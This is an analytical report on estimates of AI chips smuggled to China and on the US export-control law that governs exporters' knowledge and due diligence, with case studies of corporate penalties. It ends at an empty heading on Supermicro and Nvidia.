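The dealer model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is still closer to the dealer model's 700,000 than to the 530,000 from diversion cases, at 660,000. This is because the study averaged random draws from two lopsided distributions, and a very high draw from either one raises the average more than a very low draw reduces it.

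Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either original, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But several brokers are on both lists, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so one exaggerated report can raise both estimates. The published interval should probably be wider, particularly at the low end. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion model alone does not support that much certainty.

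### Other estimates

In October 2023, before there was much smuggling to count, CNAS (2023) simulated a concerted smuggling effort and forecast anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. In June 2025, CNAS used press reports to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives a median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.

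| Estimate, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure in the table to H100-equivalents. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older and weaker A100s, so 140,000 chips come to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 as H100s, which makes its two-year total about 37,000 too high under CNAS's assumptions. Most of the remaining gap comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips.

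The three estimates share too much evidence to confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and modelled 2025 with a similar simulation. Epoch AI also took its 2024 dealer counts and volumes from CNAS. For 2025, both relied on the same *Financial Times* report and Supermicro indictment. The indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median from 240,000 to 312,000. All three estimates are too high if the dealers exaggerated in 2024, and probably too low if journalists missed a large part of the market.

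Published figures for the smuggled share of China's computing power vary even more, mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones makes the smuggled share about a third, though it would be a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million, including about a million that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Smuggled chips are about 16% of that total, or 25% of the chips inside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, combines smuggled and remotely used chips to get a share of almost half. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so his figure isn't an independent check either.

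None of the three estimates goes beyond December 2025, and Epoch AI did not say whether smuggling would rise or fall in 2026. Controls have formally loosened, which should reduce the incentive to smuggle, and investigators have disrupted several large operations. But Nvidia's licensed sales to China had not begun by late February 2026, and the Taiwanese charges of August 2026 concern one of Nvidia's newer chips.

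### What trade figures can and cannot show

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on detection rates or dealers' claims. When one country ships goods to another, both normally record the trade, and the two records should roughly match. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have much more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

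At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the central estimate, through one country. The conversion is rough, because the goods may have crossed the border at black-market prices and some of the servers may not have held AI chips. Such gaps can also arise innocently, because countries treat goods in transit differently and an importing country may record where a server was made even if it arrived from somewhere else. Still, the gap is the best evidence so far that the large estimates are not just a product of their assumptions.

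Many readers have misread Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore as strong evidence of how many chips have reached China. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue, or $23.7 billion, to Singapore. Singapore has nowhere near enough data centres to use that many chips, so these readers conclude that the rest went to China.

The $23.7 billion in revenue that Nvidia attributes to Singapore is based on where it sends the bill. Large companies often run their purchasing through one office, so an American cloud company can be billed in Singapore for chips delivered to a data centre in the United States. Singapore's government says that goods physically delivered there account for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, which would be less than $1.3 billion for that year. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects how companies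 arrange their invoices and cannot be used to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

The low delivery figure also does not rule out diversion by companies that buy through Singapore, because it covers only the first delivery. A company registered in Singapore can have its servers sent to Malaysia and move them on from there, and none of them would count as a delivery to Singapore. National revenue totals don't show where servers end up, so investigators have to trace particular servers to find diversion.

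### Nvidia's denials and the sceptical case

For years Nvidia maintained publicly that there was no diversion to estimate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. The company held the same position that July, when the *Financial Times* published a report that was reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Nvidia told the newspaper that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew of them.

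By then there was already a good deal of evidence, though not much proof, so "no evidence" was defensible only if evidence meant a proven case. According to CNAS, six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and in February 2025 Singapore had charged three men in a case that prosecutors said involved $390 million worth of servers. One of the brokers on Epoch AI's list, who calls himself William, had arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to the press account of that deal, Nvidia staff made a mandatory visit to check the installation because the order was so large. That account comes from a broker, and no court has tested it.

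Huang gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, blaming a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). When Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on the earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. In his opening statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia now bases its defence on what it believed about its customers instead of disputing that smuggling happens.

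Counting only the American prosecutions, without extrapolating, gives roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the central estimate. The $510 million in Supermicro servers converts to about 29,000 at Epoch AI's ratio. Hao Global, ALX and Janford Realtor add about 3,500, and Earthmade perhaps 8,500 if its servers held H100s. Most of this is alleged rather than proven. The total is a useful floor, but it would cover the whole trade only if prosecutors had found every scheme and put a figure on every server, and even in the Supermicro case they have not put a figure on every server.

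Nvidia's argument about service and support is stronger as evidence of how useful smuggled chips are than of how many there are, because dealers can sell a chip whether or not Nvidia will repair it. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since it is also unclear how easily other engineers can fix Nvidia hardware. If many of the chips sit in small installations or break down early, 660,000 H100-equivalents would add less to China's AI development than the same number in one well-run data centre. They would also leave Chinese companies behind the largest American ones. Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that closing most of that gap would take millions of chips, more than smuggling seemed likely to supply.

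## What US law requires an exporter to know and check

Jensen Huang told the Senate he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That is a legal as well as a political defence, because several US export rules apply only to a seller with "knowledge" of a problem. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "knowledge" broadly enough to cover strong suspicion. Other rules apply even if the seller suspected nothing.

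### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge the same way whether a rule uses "know", "reason to know" or "reason to believe". The simplest form is positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to arise. A sales manager has it if the customer has told him that the servers will go to Shenzhen.

A person also has knowledge if they are aware of "a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will arise, though the definition gives no percentage. BIS infers this awareness from two kinds of conduct named in the definition. Conscious disregard means knowing the facts and going ahead anyway, as when a clerk notices that the buyer's address is a car park and still ships the servers. Wilful avoidance means deliberately not learning the facts, as when a manager cancels a site visit because he is afraid of what the visitors will find.

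Carelessness is harder to fit within the definition of knowledge. In 2004 BIS proposed removing the words "high probability" from the definition and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold exporters to what a sensible company would have realised. The definition in force in August 2026 contained neither change. An exporter that honestly missed an obvious warning sign can therefore argue that it lacked knowledge, although the more obvious the sign, the harder that is to believe. The August 2026 wording predates the November 2026 rule, which amends the parts of the EAR that contain the definition and the red flags.

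NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, notes that the "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in US anti-bribery law since 1988, where it matters most when companies pay bribes through agents. Chip diversion raises the same difficulty, because the wrongdoing usually happens at least one step away from the company with the most money and legal resources.

The law is less clear on when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that neither the EAR's definition of knowledge nor its section on violations answers this. BIS warns in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. If two senior people at Supermicro deceived its compliance team, as prosecutors allege, BIS could argue that the company knew too. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, could answer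 that it was the victim.

### Dealing in diverted goods

BIS's *Part 736* sets out the ten general prohibitions in the EAR. General Prohibition One bars anyone from sending a controlled item without a licence to a country for which the EAR require one, and it doesn't mention knowledge. General Prohibition Five, which covers banned users and uses, applies only to people who act "knowingly".

General Prohibition Ten also applies to companies other than the exporter, such as banks, warehouses and repair companies. Nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, transport, forward or service an item if they know that someone has broken, is about to break or intends to break the export rules in connection with it. No licence exception overrides this prohibition.

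Prohibition Ten also covers sales inside the United States. Several of the alleged schemes began with an American company buying from an American seller. In Operation Gatekeeper, a North Carolina supplier sold H100s and H200s to Hao Global, a Houston company. General Prohibition One would not normally apply to that sale, because the supplier exported nothing, but Prohibition Ten would apply if the supplier knew what Hao Global intended.

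The prohibition applies to the item rather than the customer. If a server maker learns that a buyer has diverted 100 servers, it may not repair those servers or supply parts for them. It may still sell the buyer different servers, but it would have strong reason to suspect the new order.

### Red flags and self-blinding

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how to meet the knowledge standard. If nothing in the information that reaches a company looks abnormal, the company may rely on its customer's statements and repeat them in export documents. Without a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the EAR, BIS says, "there is no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify" or otherwise check what the customer has told them.

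A red flag is a circumstance that suggests an improper destination, user or use. Once one appears, the exporter can no longer rely on the customer's word. BIS's list had 29 red flags in January 2026, one of them suspended, and several closely match the criminal cases. One is a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, as in the ALX shipments. Another is a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business. BIS's example is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, and the same flag applies to a property firm or a fitness electronics company buying AI servers.

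Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, then re-examine everything it knows. If the explanation is satisfactory, it may go ahead. If not, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. An exporter that proceeds anyway risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge. The server maker in the Thai case did roughly what BIS asks when it questioned the order and put it on hold.

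BIS uses the term "self-blinding" for a company's deliberate avoidance of red flags. Its example is a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the product is going. Such a policy does not protect the firm, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS says a firm may also be blinding itself if it has no procedure for passing employees' suspicions to responsible senior officials.

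However, the rule against self-blinding covers only information that comes to the firm "in the normal course of business". A company that stops collecting end users' names because it dislikes the answers is blinding itself, but one that never collected them is in a safer legal position, at least until a red flag appears. The standard therefore gives exporters some reason not to build systems that would collect more information.

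The guidance is advisory, and BIS states in it that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. But an exporter that ignored a red flag on a published list will struggle to deny conscious disregard.

### What BIS added for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, adds a second list of warning signs, specific to AI chips. It contains eleven red flags and seven recommended checks. Some of the flags describe ordinary shell companies, such as a customer that has almost no online presence or gives a home address and no other place where a large order of chips could run. Others apply when a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers, or when a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

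One red flag covers any customer that received no exports of advanced AI chips before October 2022, which includes most AI cloud companies founded since then, honest or not. A second covers customers that received such exports before that date and have received many more since. Taken literally, the two flags cover much of the market. Because a red flag creates a duty to inquire, a cautious seller would have to investigate almost every new buyer and would keep little of its right to rely on a customer's word.

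BIS recommends its seven checks for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should look up when the customer was founded and who owns it, consider whether the order suits the customer's business, and warn the customer that the chips are subject to US export controls. The seller should also get a certificate naming the end user and the intended use, and a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS describes visiting the site, or having an independent auditor confirm it, as a best practice.

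The last check is extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. A 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the chip's share of the server and cooling. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s, so a seller that investigated only sites of 10 megawatts or more would now miss many that could need one.

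The May 2025 document is also advice. BIS wrote that companies "should" take these steps, and said it was not asking companies with their own certificates to replace them. A seller does not break the law merely by skipping a site visit, but the skipped visit may help prove that it sold with knowledge, which is illegal.

BIS's foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and chip foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, have had to comply since 31 January (BIS, 2025). The Chinese company Huawei had earlier used an intermediary to order advanced chips, potentially millions of them, from the foundry TSMC, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

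Under the foundry rule, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip it makes belongs to the most tightly controlled category and is meant for data centres, and so must the companies that package and test the chip. They can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, and in certain other ways. An exporter of servers, by contrast, may ordinarily believe its customer until something looks wrong. The foundry rule also provides for vetting forms on designers and quarterly reports from foundries to BIS.

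Warren argued that BIS had disabled the rule by accident. The presumption determines how to classify a chip but does not itself require a licence. It relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing for that. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, she wrote, foundries could once again supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries. The November 2026 rule addresses part of her complaint. It requires licences for Malaysia and Singapore, the two countries she named, but does not restore worldwide licensing. Morrison Foerster explain that it also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

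Licensed H200 sales to China have their own binding requirements. Under the January rule (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures", in addition to providing certifications about American supply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists customer screening and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. Breaking the terms of a licence violates General Prohibition Nine, and making a false statement in an application is also a violation. These duties apply only to licensed sales, so they do not cover smugglers, who do not apply for licences.

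In June 2026 FDD complained that BIS had not required chip producers to perform due diligence to keep their products from Chinese subsidiaries abroad. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS partly addresses this by stating that chip exporters, foundries and data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect Chinese ownership. But the licence requirement for data centres still depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. An exporter that made no checks and sold to a data centre full of Chinese tenants would presumably face a charge of wilful avoidance.

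An exporter needs a licence if the buyer's "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters in China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, so even a diligent exporter may be unable to tell whether the rule covers a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Singaporean group. Holland & Knight (2026) advise exporters to research the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users, which will at least show them when this question arises.

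| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | What it asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Prohibition Ten | Anyone who handles the item | No dealing in it with knowledge of a violation | Binding |
| "Know Your Customer" guidance | All exporters | Resolve red flags, do not self-blind | Advice, but ignoring it can help prove knowledge |
| Guidance of May 2025 | Sellers of AI chips and servers | Check ownership, end use and data centre | Advice, with the same effect |
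| Foundry rule of January 2025 | Foundries and chip packagers | Presume control unless evidence overcomes it | Binding |
| H200 conditions of January 2026 | Applicants for H200 licences | Certify supply, testing and the buyer's security | Binding on licensed sales |
| November 2026 rule | Chip exporters, foundries, data centres | Robust checks on customers; licences for some sales | Binding |

### Criminal and civil liability

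To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation applied. Prosecutors therefore emphasise concealment in indictments. Dummy servers and a message telling colleagues not to mention China help show this knowledge, because people seldom hide a sale they believe to be legal.

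BIS can bring a civil case without proving wilfulness and, for some violations, without proving any fault, a standard known as strict liability. A company that sends a controlled server to China without a licence violates General Prohibition One even if the cause was an employee misreading the chip's specifications. BIS still has to show knowledge for a charge under General Prohibition Ten. In the Amplifier Research case, it charged the company with acting with knowledge in addition to the illegal exports themselves.

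According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum criminal penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount dates from January 2025 and was still BIS's published figure in August 2026. It rarely matters for AI servers because a single server typically sells for more than about $187,000, the point above which twice the transaction value is greater. A completed illegal export of the $61.8 million order in the Thai case could have exposed the seller to a civil penalty of up to $123.6 million. For a large company, the civil maximum can therefore be far more than the criminal fine under the same statute. The penalties BIS has imposed on companies are usually well below the maximum.

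BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars the company from every transaction under the EAR and forbids others to take part in such transactions with it. A server maker that sells worldwide might well fear this more than a fine. BIS can impose a temporary denial, for up to 180 days at a time, without first hearing the company's side. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years.

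An exporter may be strictly liable for an unlicensed export even when it was entitled to rely on what its customer said. Suppose a buyer in Japan deceives a careful exporter and sends the servers straight on to Shanghai, as it had always planned. On a literal reading, the exporter has made an unlicensed export to China, because licensing depends on the final destination. BIS's guidance suggests that an exporter with no red flags "should be able to proceed", but the guidance does not change the EAR, so it cannot be a complete defence. In practice, the exporter depends on BIS's discretion.

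### Three hypothetical sales

The knowledge standard matters most where the destination does not itself require a licence, because no official reviews the order beforehand. Each of the following sales is therefore from an American server maker to a buyer in Japan, a country through which eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case allegedly passed.

In the first example, a four-month-old company with no website orders 500 servers with eight chips each, worth about $134 million at the prices in the criminal cases. The seller cannot simply accept the buyer's word, because the buyer has little business history, no online presence and no record of receiving such chips before October 2022, all of which are warning signs on BIS's lists. The seller has to find out who owns the company, who will use the servers and where they will run. The servers would need between five and six megawatts, so the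 buyer should be able to name a site and show a power contract.

There may be an innocent explanation. Investors often set up a new company for each data centre, and that company may have no reason to advertise. The law doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. BIS asks whether the exporter can explain or justify the red flags, and one official might accept a signed letter from the data centre while another would expect a visit. The seller can ask BIS in advance by applying for a licence, but the delay may lose the order. But if the buyer refuses to answer, the seller should decline the order or take it to BIS.

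In the second sale, a distributor that has bought from the server maker for ten years orders 100 servers and will not name its customer. This is almost exactly the situation in one of BIS's red flags, which covers orders through a distributor that will not itself be the end user, where the real owner or user is uncertain. BIS singles out advanced computing items as goods for which a seller would normally have that information. The distributor may be withholding the name because it fears that the server maker will sell to the customer directly, which is a common worry in the trade. Its ten years of good conduct are reassuring about the distributor itself, but the server maker cannot use them to judge an unnamed customer.

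The seller must therefore resolve the uncertainty before it ships. The distributor could give its customer's name to the seller's compliance staff on condition that they keep it from the sales team, or an independent auditor could check the customer. It is much less clear what the seller must do if the distributor has no customer yet and is buying for stock. BIS's May 2025 guidance lists "maintained for stock" among the uses a customer can declare. BIS suggests that the customer promise to follow the EAR and pass the same obligations on to its own buyers, but it does not explain whether that promise is enough to resolve the red flag, or whether the seller has to ask again when the distributor finds a buyer.

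In the third sale, a cloud company passes every check, installs 200 servers in its own data centre and runs them for a year. Then it sells them to a firm that ships them to China. The original sale was lawful if the server maker had no knowledge of any such plan at the time. The cloud company needs its own licence for a re-export, or for an in-country transfer to an unauthorised user, and it is liable if it sells without one. It may also have to notify BIS, because under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), statements made in connection with an export remain in effect, and whoever made them must report any change in a material fact to BIS in writing.

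Once the server maker learns of the resale, Prohibition Ten bars it from repairing or upgrading those servers, and any new order from the cloud company comes with a serious red flag. BIS also lists a request to service an item as a red flag when the seller has reason to doubt that the item had the necessary licence. Nvidia's policy of servicing only authorised products is consistent with this.

It is harder to say whether the server maker had to find out about the diversion. The "Know Your Customer" guidance contains no general duty to monitor goods after a sale, but it does forbid sellers to cut off information that would normally reach them. For servers, that information includes warranty claims, support calls and requests for software updates. If the support department gets a call from Shanghai about a machine sold to Japan, the company may already have knowledge, even if nobody passes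 the message on. The law is unclear on whether the company has knowledge if the information sits unread in a database.

A smuggler could also make a planned diversion look like this third case by waiting to resell. If the cloud company intended from the start to sell to China after a year, the original export was part of an illegal scheme, even though the server maker's paperwork would be the same as in the third case.

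### How far a chip designer must look

Nvidia is further from the end user than the server maker in any of these sales, but no provision above lets a chip designer stop checking after a set number of steps in the supply chain. Strict liability for an unlicensed export applies most naturally to the company that made the export. To hold the designer responsible for a diversion three sales later, BIS would usually have to show that the designer knew of, caused or aided the violation.

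Warren has argued for a demanding reading of the law. In a letter of 1 June 2026 to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that Nvidia and similar companies "may need to exercise heightened diligence" if buyers could divert or misuse their products. She relied on the red-flag guidance and the prohibition on causing or aiding a violation, and asked whether the audit committee had reviewed Nvidia's checks on customers and its monitoring of products after sale. Her "may" reflects the law fairly, because the guidance creates a duty to investigate abnormal circumstances that come to a company's attention. The indictments of Supermicro's former executives and others have brought many such circumstances to Nvidia's attention, but the guidance does not obviously require Nvidia to investigate every buyer of every server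 in advance.

The November 2026 rule strengthens Warren's argument, since its duty of robust due diligence covers "chip exporters". But BIS describes it as due diligence on "their customers". Read narrowly, this requires Nvidia to examine the server maker and its owners, which would reveal nothing about a front company in Southeast Asia. The phrase could also include everyone down to the data centre, because the licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power there. This wider reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the narrow one is easier to comply with. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

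Until BIS or a court decides, Nvidia's legal exposure depends heavily on what it happens to learn. Its staff had doubts about the Thai order, so it could hardly have claimed ignorance if the sale had gone ahead. If one of its managers approved the Taiwanese order, as prosecutors say, that would raise the unsettled question of when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. When a distributor makes small sales from stock, Nvidia probably has no knowledge, as currently defined, that would make it liable.

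## Penalties on companies for exports that went astray

US prosecutors have mostly charged individuals and small firms with smuggling AI chips. Several large technology companies have paid heavy penalties for other exports to China, and three of them, Applied Materials, Seagate and Cadence, admitted the conduct when they settled. Applied Materials and Seagate knew who their customer was, as did many people at Cadence, so none of the three could plausibly claim that an outside buyer had deceived it.

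### Applied Materials and Seagate

Applied Materials, a California company that makes machines for chip factories, sold ion implanters to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. Ion implanters fire charged particles into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to supply these machines to SMIC. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

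Applied Materials sought licences, but it also began to send the machines through South Korea. It partly built each one in Massachusetts and shipped it with the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, which finished the assembly, tested it and sent it to SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 such shipments and two attempts between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million in total.

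Applied Materials knew who the customer was and knew about the licence requirement. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. By BIS's own account, the company misunderstood the law. Its trade staff believed that work done in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products outside the EAR, but that test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment passed their mistaken checklist.

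BIS did not charge Applied Materials with knowingly breaking the rules, but still fined it $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) called this the statutory maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. Applied Materials therefore got no reduction for any cooperation. BIS also ordered two audits and a three-year denial of export privileges, but suspended the denial as long as the company pays and completes the audits on time. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. Supply Chain Dive, citing the company, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

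BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. In August 2020 it had extended its export controls on Huawei to certain foreign-made goods, including hard drives made with US technology. The only two other hard drive makers stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue and became Huawei's sole supplier. Over the next 13 months it sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion and extended it more than $1 billion in credit, according to BIS (2023). BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on the sales. It also imposed audits and a suspended five-year denial order, and announced no credit for disclosure or cooperation.

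### Cadence

Cadence, another California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its Shanghai subsidiary had a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put this military university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. The subsidiary kept selling and lending products to CSCC until September 2020. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 transactions worth about $45.3 million.

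The Cadence case is closer to the chip cases because the paperwork hid the end user, but some of Cadence's own employees helped to hide it. In May 2015 the head of sales in China warned colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Technicians installed equipment on the university's campus. Staff in China hid CSCC's connection to the university from Cadence's export compliance team, and some of them earned commission on the sales.

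Managers at the parent company also had reason to ask questions. In 2016 the vice president for Asia wrote that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the machine that had put the university on the Entity List. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, which is a weak check when the customer's identity is in doubt. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English" online, and that Cadence had never obtained financial information on CSCC in nine years of credit reviews. A finance executive suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

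Cadence's American lawyers tightened their checks in response to a rule change, found the connection in September 2020, and stopped the sales. The company then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer of software and designs to Phytium under General Prohibition Ten, because Cadence by then had reason to know that the original exports were illegal.

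In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and $95.3 million in civil penalties. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so it owed just over $140 million in total. Cadence had not voluntarily disclosed the conduct to the Justice Department. It got 20% off the maximum criminal fine for partial cooperation, but did not receive full credit because it did not volunteer relevant messages or arrange interviews with some of its staff in China.

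BIS based 57 of its 61 charges against Cadence on knowledge, relying on "reason to know" for the sales to CSCC. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* points out that BIS more commonly cites the provision that needs no proof of knowledge. A lawyer quoted in Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* called it the most significant case so far in which BIS had used the full definition of knowledge, including awareness of a high probability. BIS also treated what salespeople and technicians knew as the company's knowledge, even though the compliance team did not know it. No court has tested that position, because Cadence settled.

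### What the penalties depended on

| Company | Exports at issue | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of exports | Credit for disclosure or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | No reduction |
| Cadence | $45 million | Just over $140 million | 3.1 | 20% off the criminal fine |
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 | None announced |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | Cooperated and avoided prosecution |

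Bosch, the German engineering company, sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*). It was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy that rewards cooperation, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Relative to the value of the goods, Bosch paid a quarter of what Applied Materials paid.

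The penalties do not closely match how much each company was to blame. Applied Materials misread the law and paid the maximum. Seagate kept selling after both its competitors had stopped, and paid about a seventh of $2.2 billion, which is twice the value of its sales. One possible reason is that BIS looked at profit in Seagate's case, and hard drives have low margins. Four cases under two administrations are too few to establish a formula, but they show that a company can pay the maximum without anyone proving bad faith.

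### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The closest precedent for a supplier whose customer diverted the goods involves TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a chip from TSMC that matched one found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) calls Sophgo a Huawei front company and says the exports took place in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

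Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). Unnamed sources in the story said the penalty could be $1 billion or more, based on the maximum of twice the transaction value. A $1 billion maximum would imply sales of $500 million, or about $170 a chip if all three million chips are included.

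TSMC's defence resembles the one a server maker would use. It wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a fair point about users, but the argument is less convincing when applied to the chips themselves, because a foundry manufactures from the customer's design and can examine what it is making. Until last month, a foundry could take the customer's word for how powerful a chip was. The November 2026 rule ended that, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026).

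BIS would not necessarily win a contested case against TSMC. The Huawei rule it used against Seagate applies only if the supplier has knowledge that a listed Huawei company is a party to the transaction. Seagate plainly had that knowledge. TSMC could say it thought it was supplying Sophgo, and BIS would have to show that TSMC was at least aware of a high probability that Huawei was behind the order. BIS may find it easier to rely on the October 2022 licence requirement for China, which applies whoever the buyer is. That argument would depend on the chip's performance and where TSMC delivered it.

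No charge against TSMC or settlement with it is publicly known. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, relayed Reuters' warning that it was unclear how or when the matter would end, and it is still unclear 20 months later. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but he cited only the report of a possible fine. In February 2026 BIS ranked Applied Materials' penalty as its second largest, behind Seagate's, so it cannot have announced a $1 billion penalty before then.

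The government has meanwhile changed the rules for future orders. TSMC will now halt some Chinese orders for chips made with 16-nanometre or more advanced processes unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Chinese designers would mostly have to use much older processes, so the Sophgo affair will also hurt honest ones.

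### Where Supermicro and Nvidia stand

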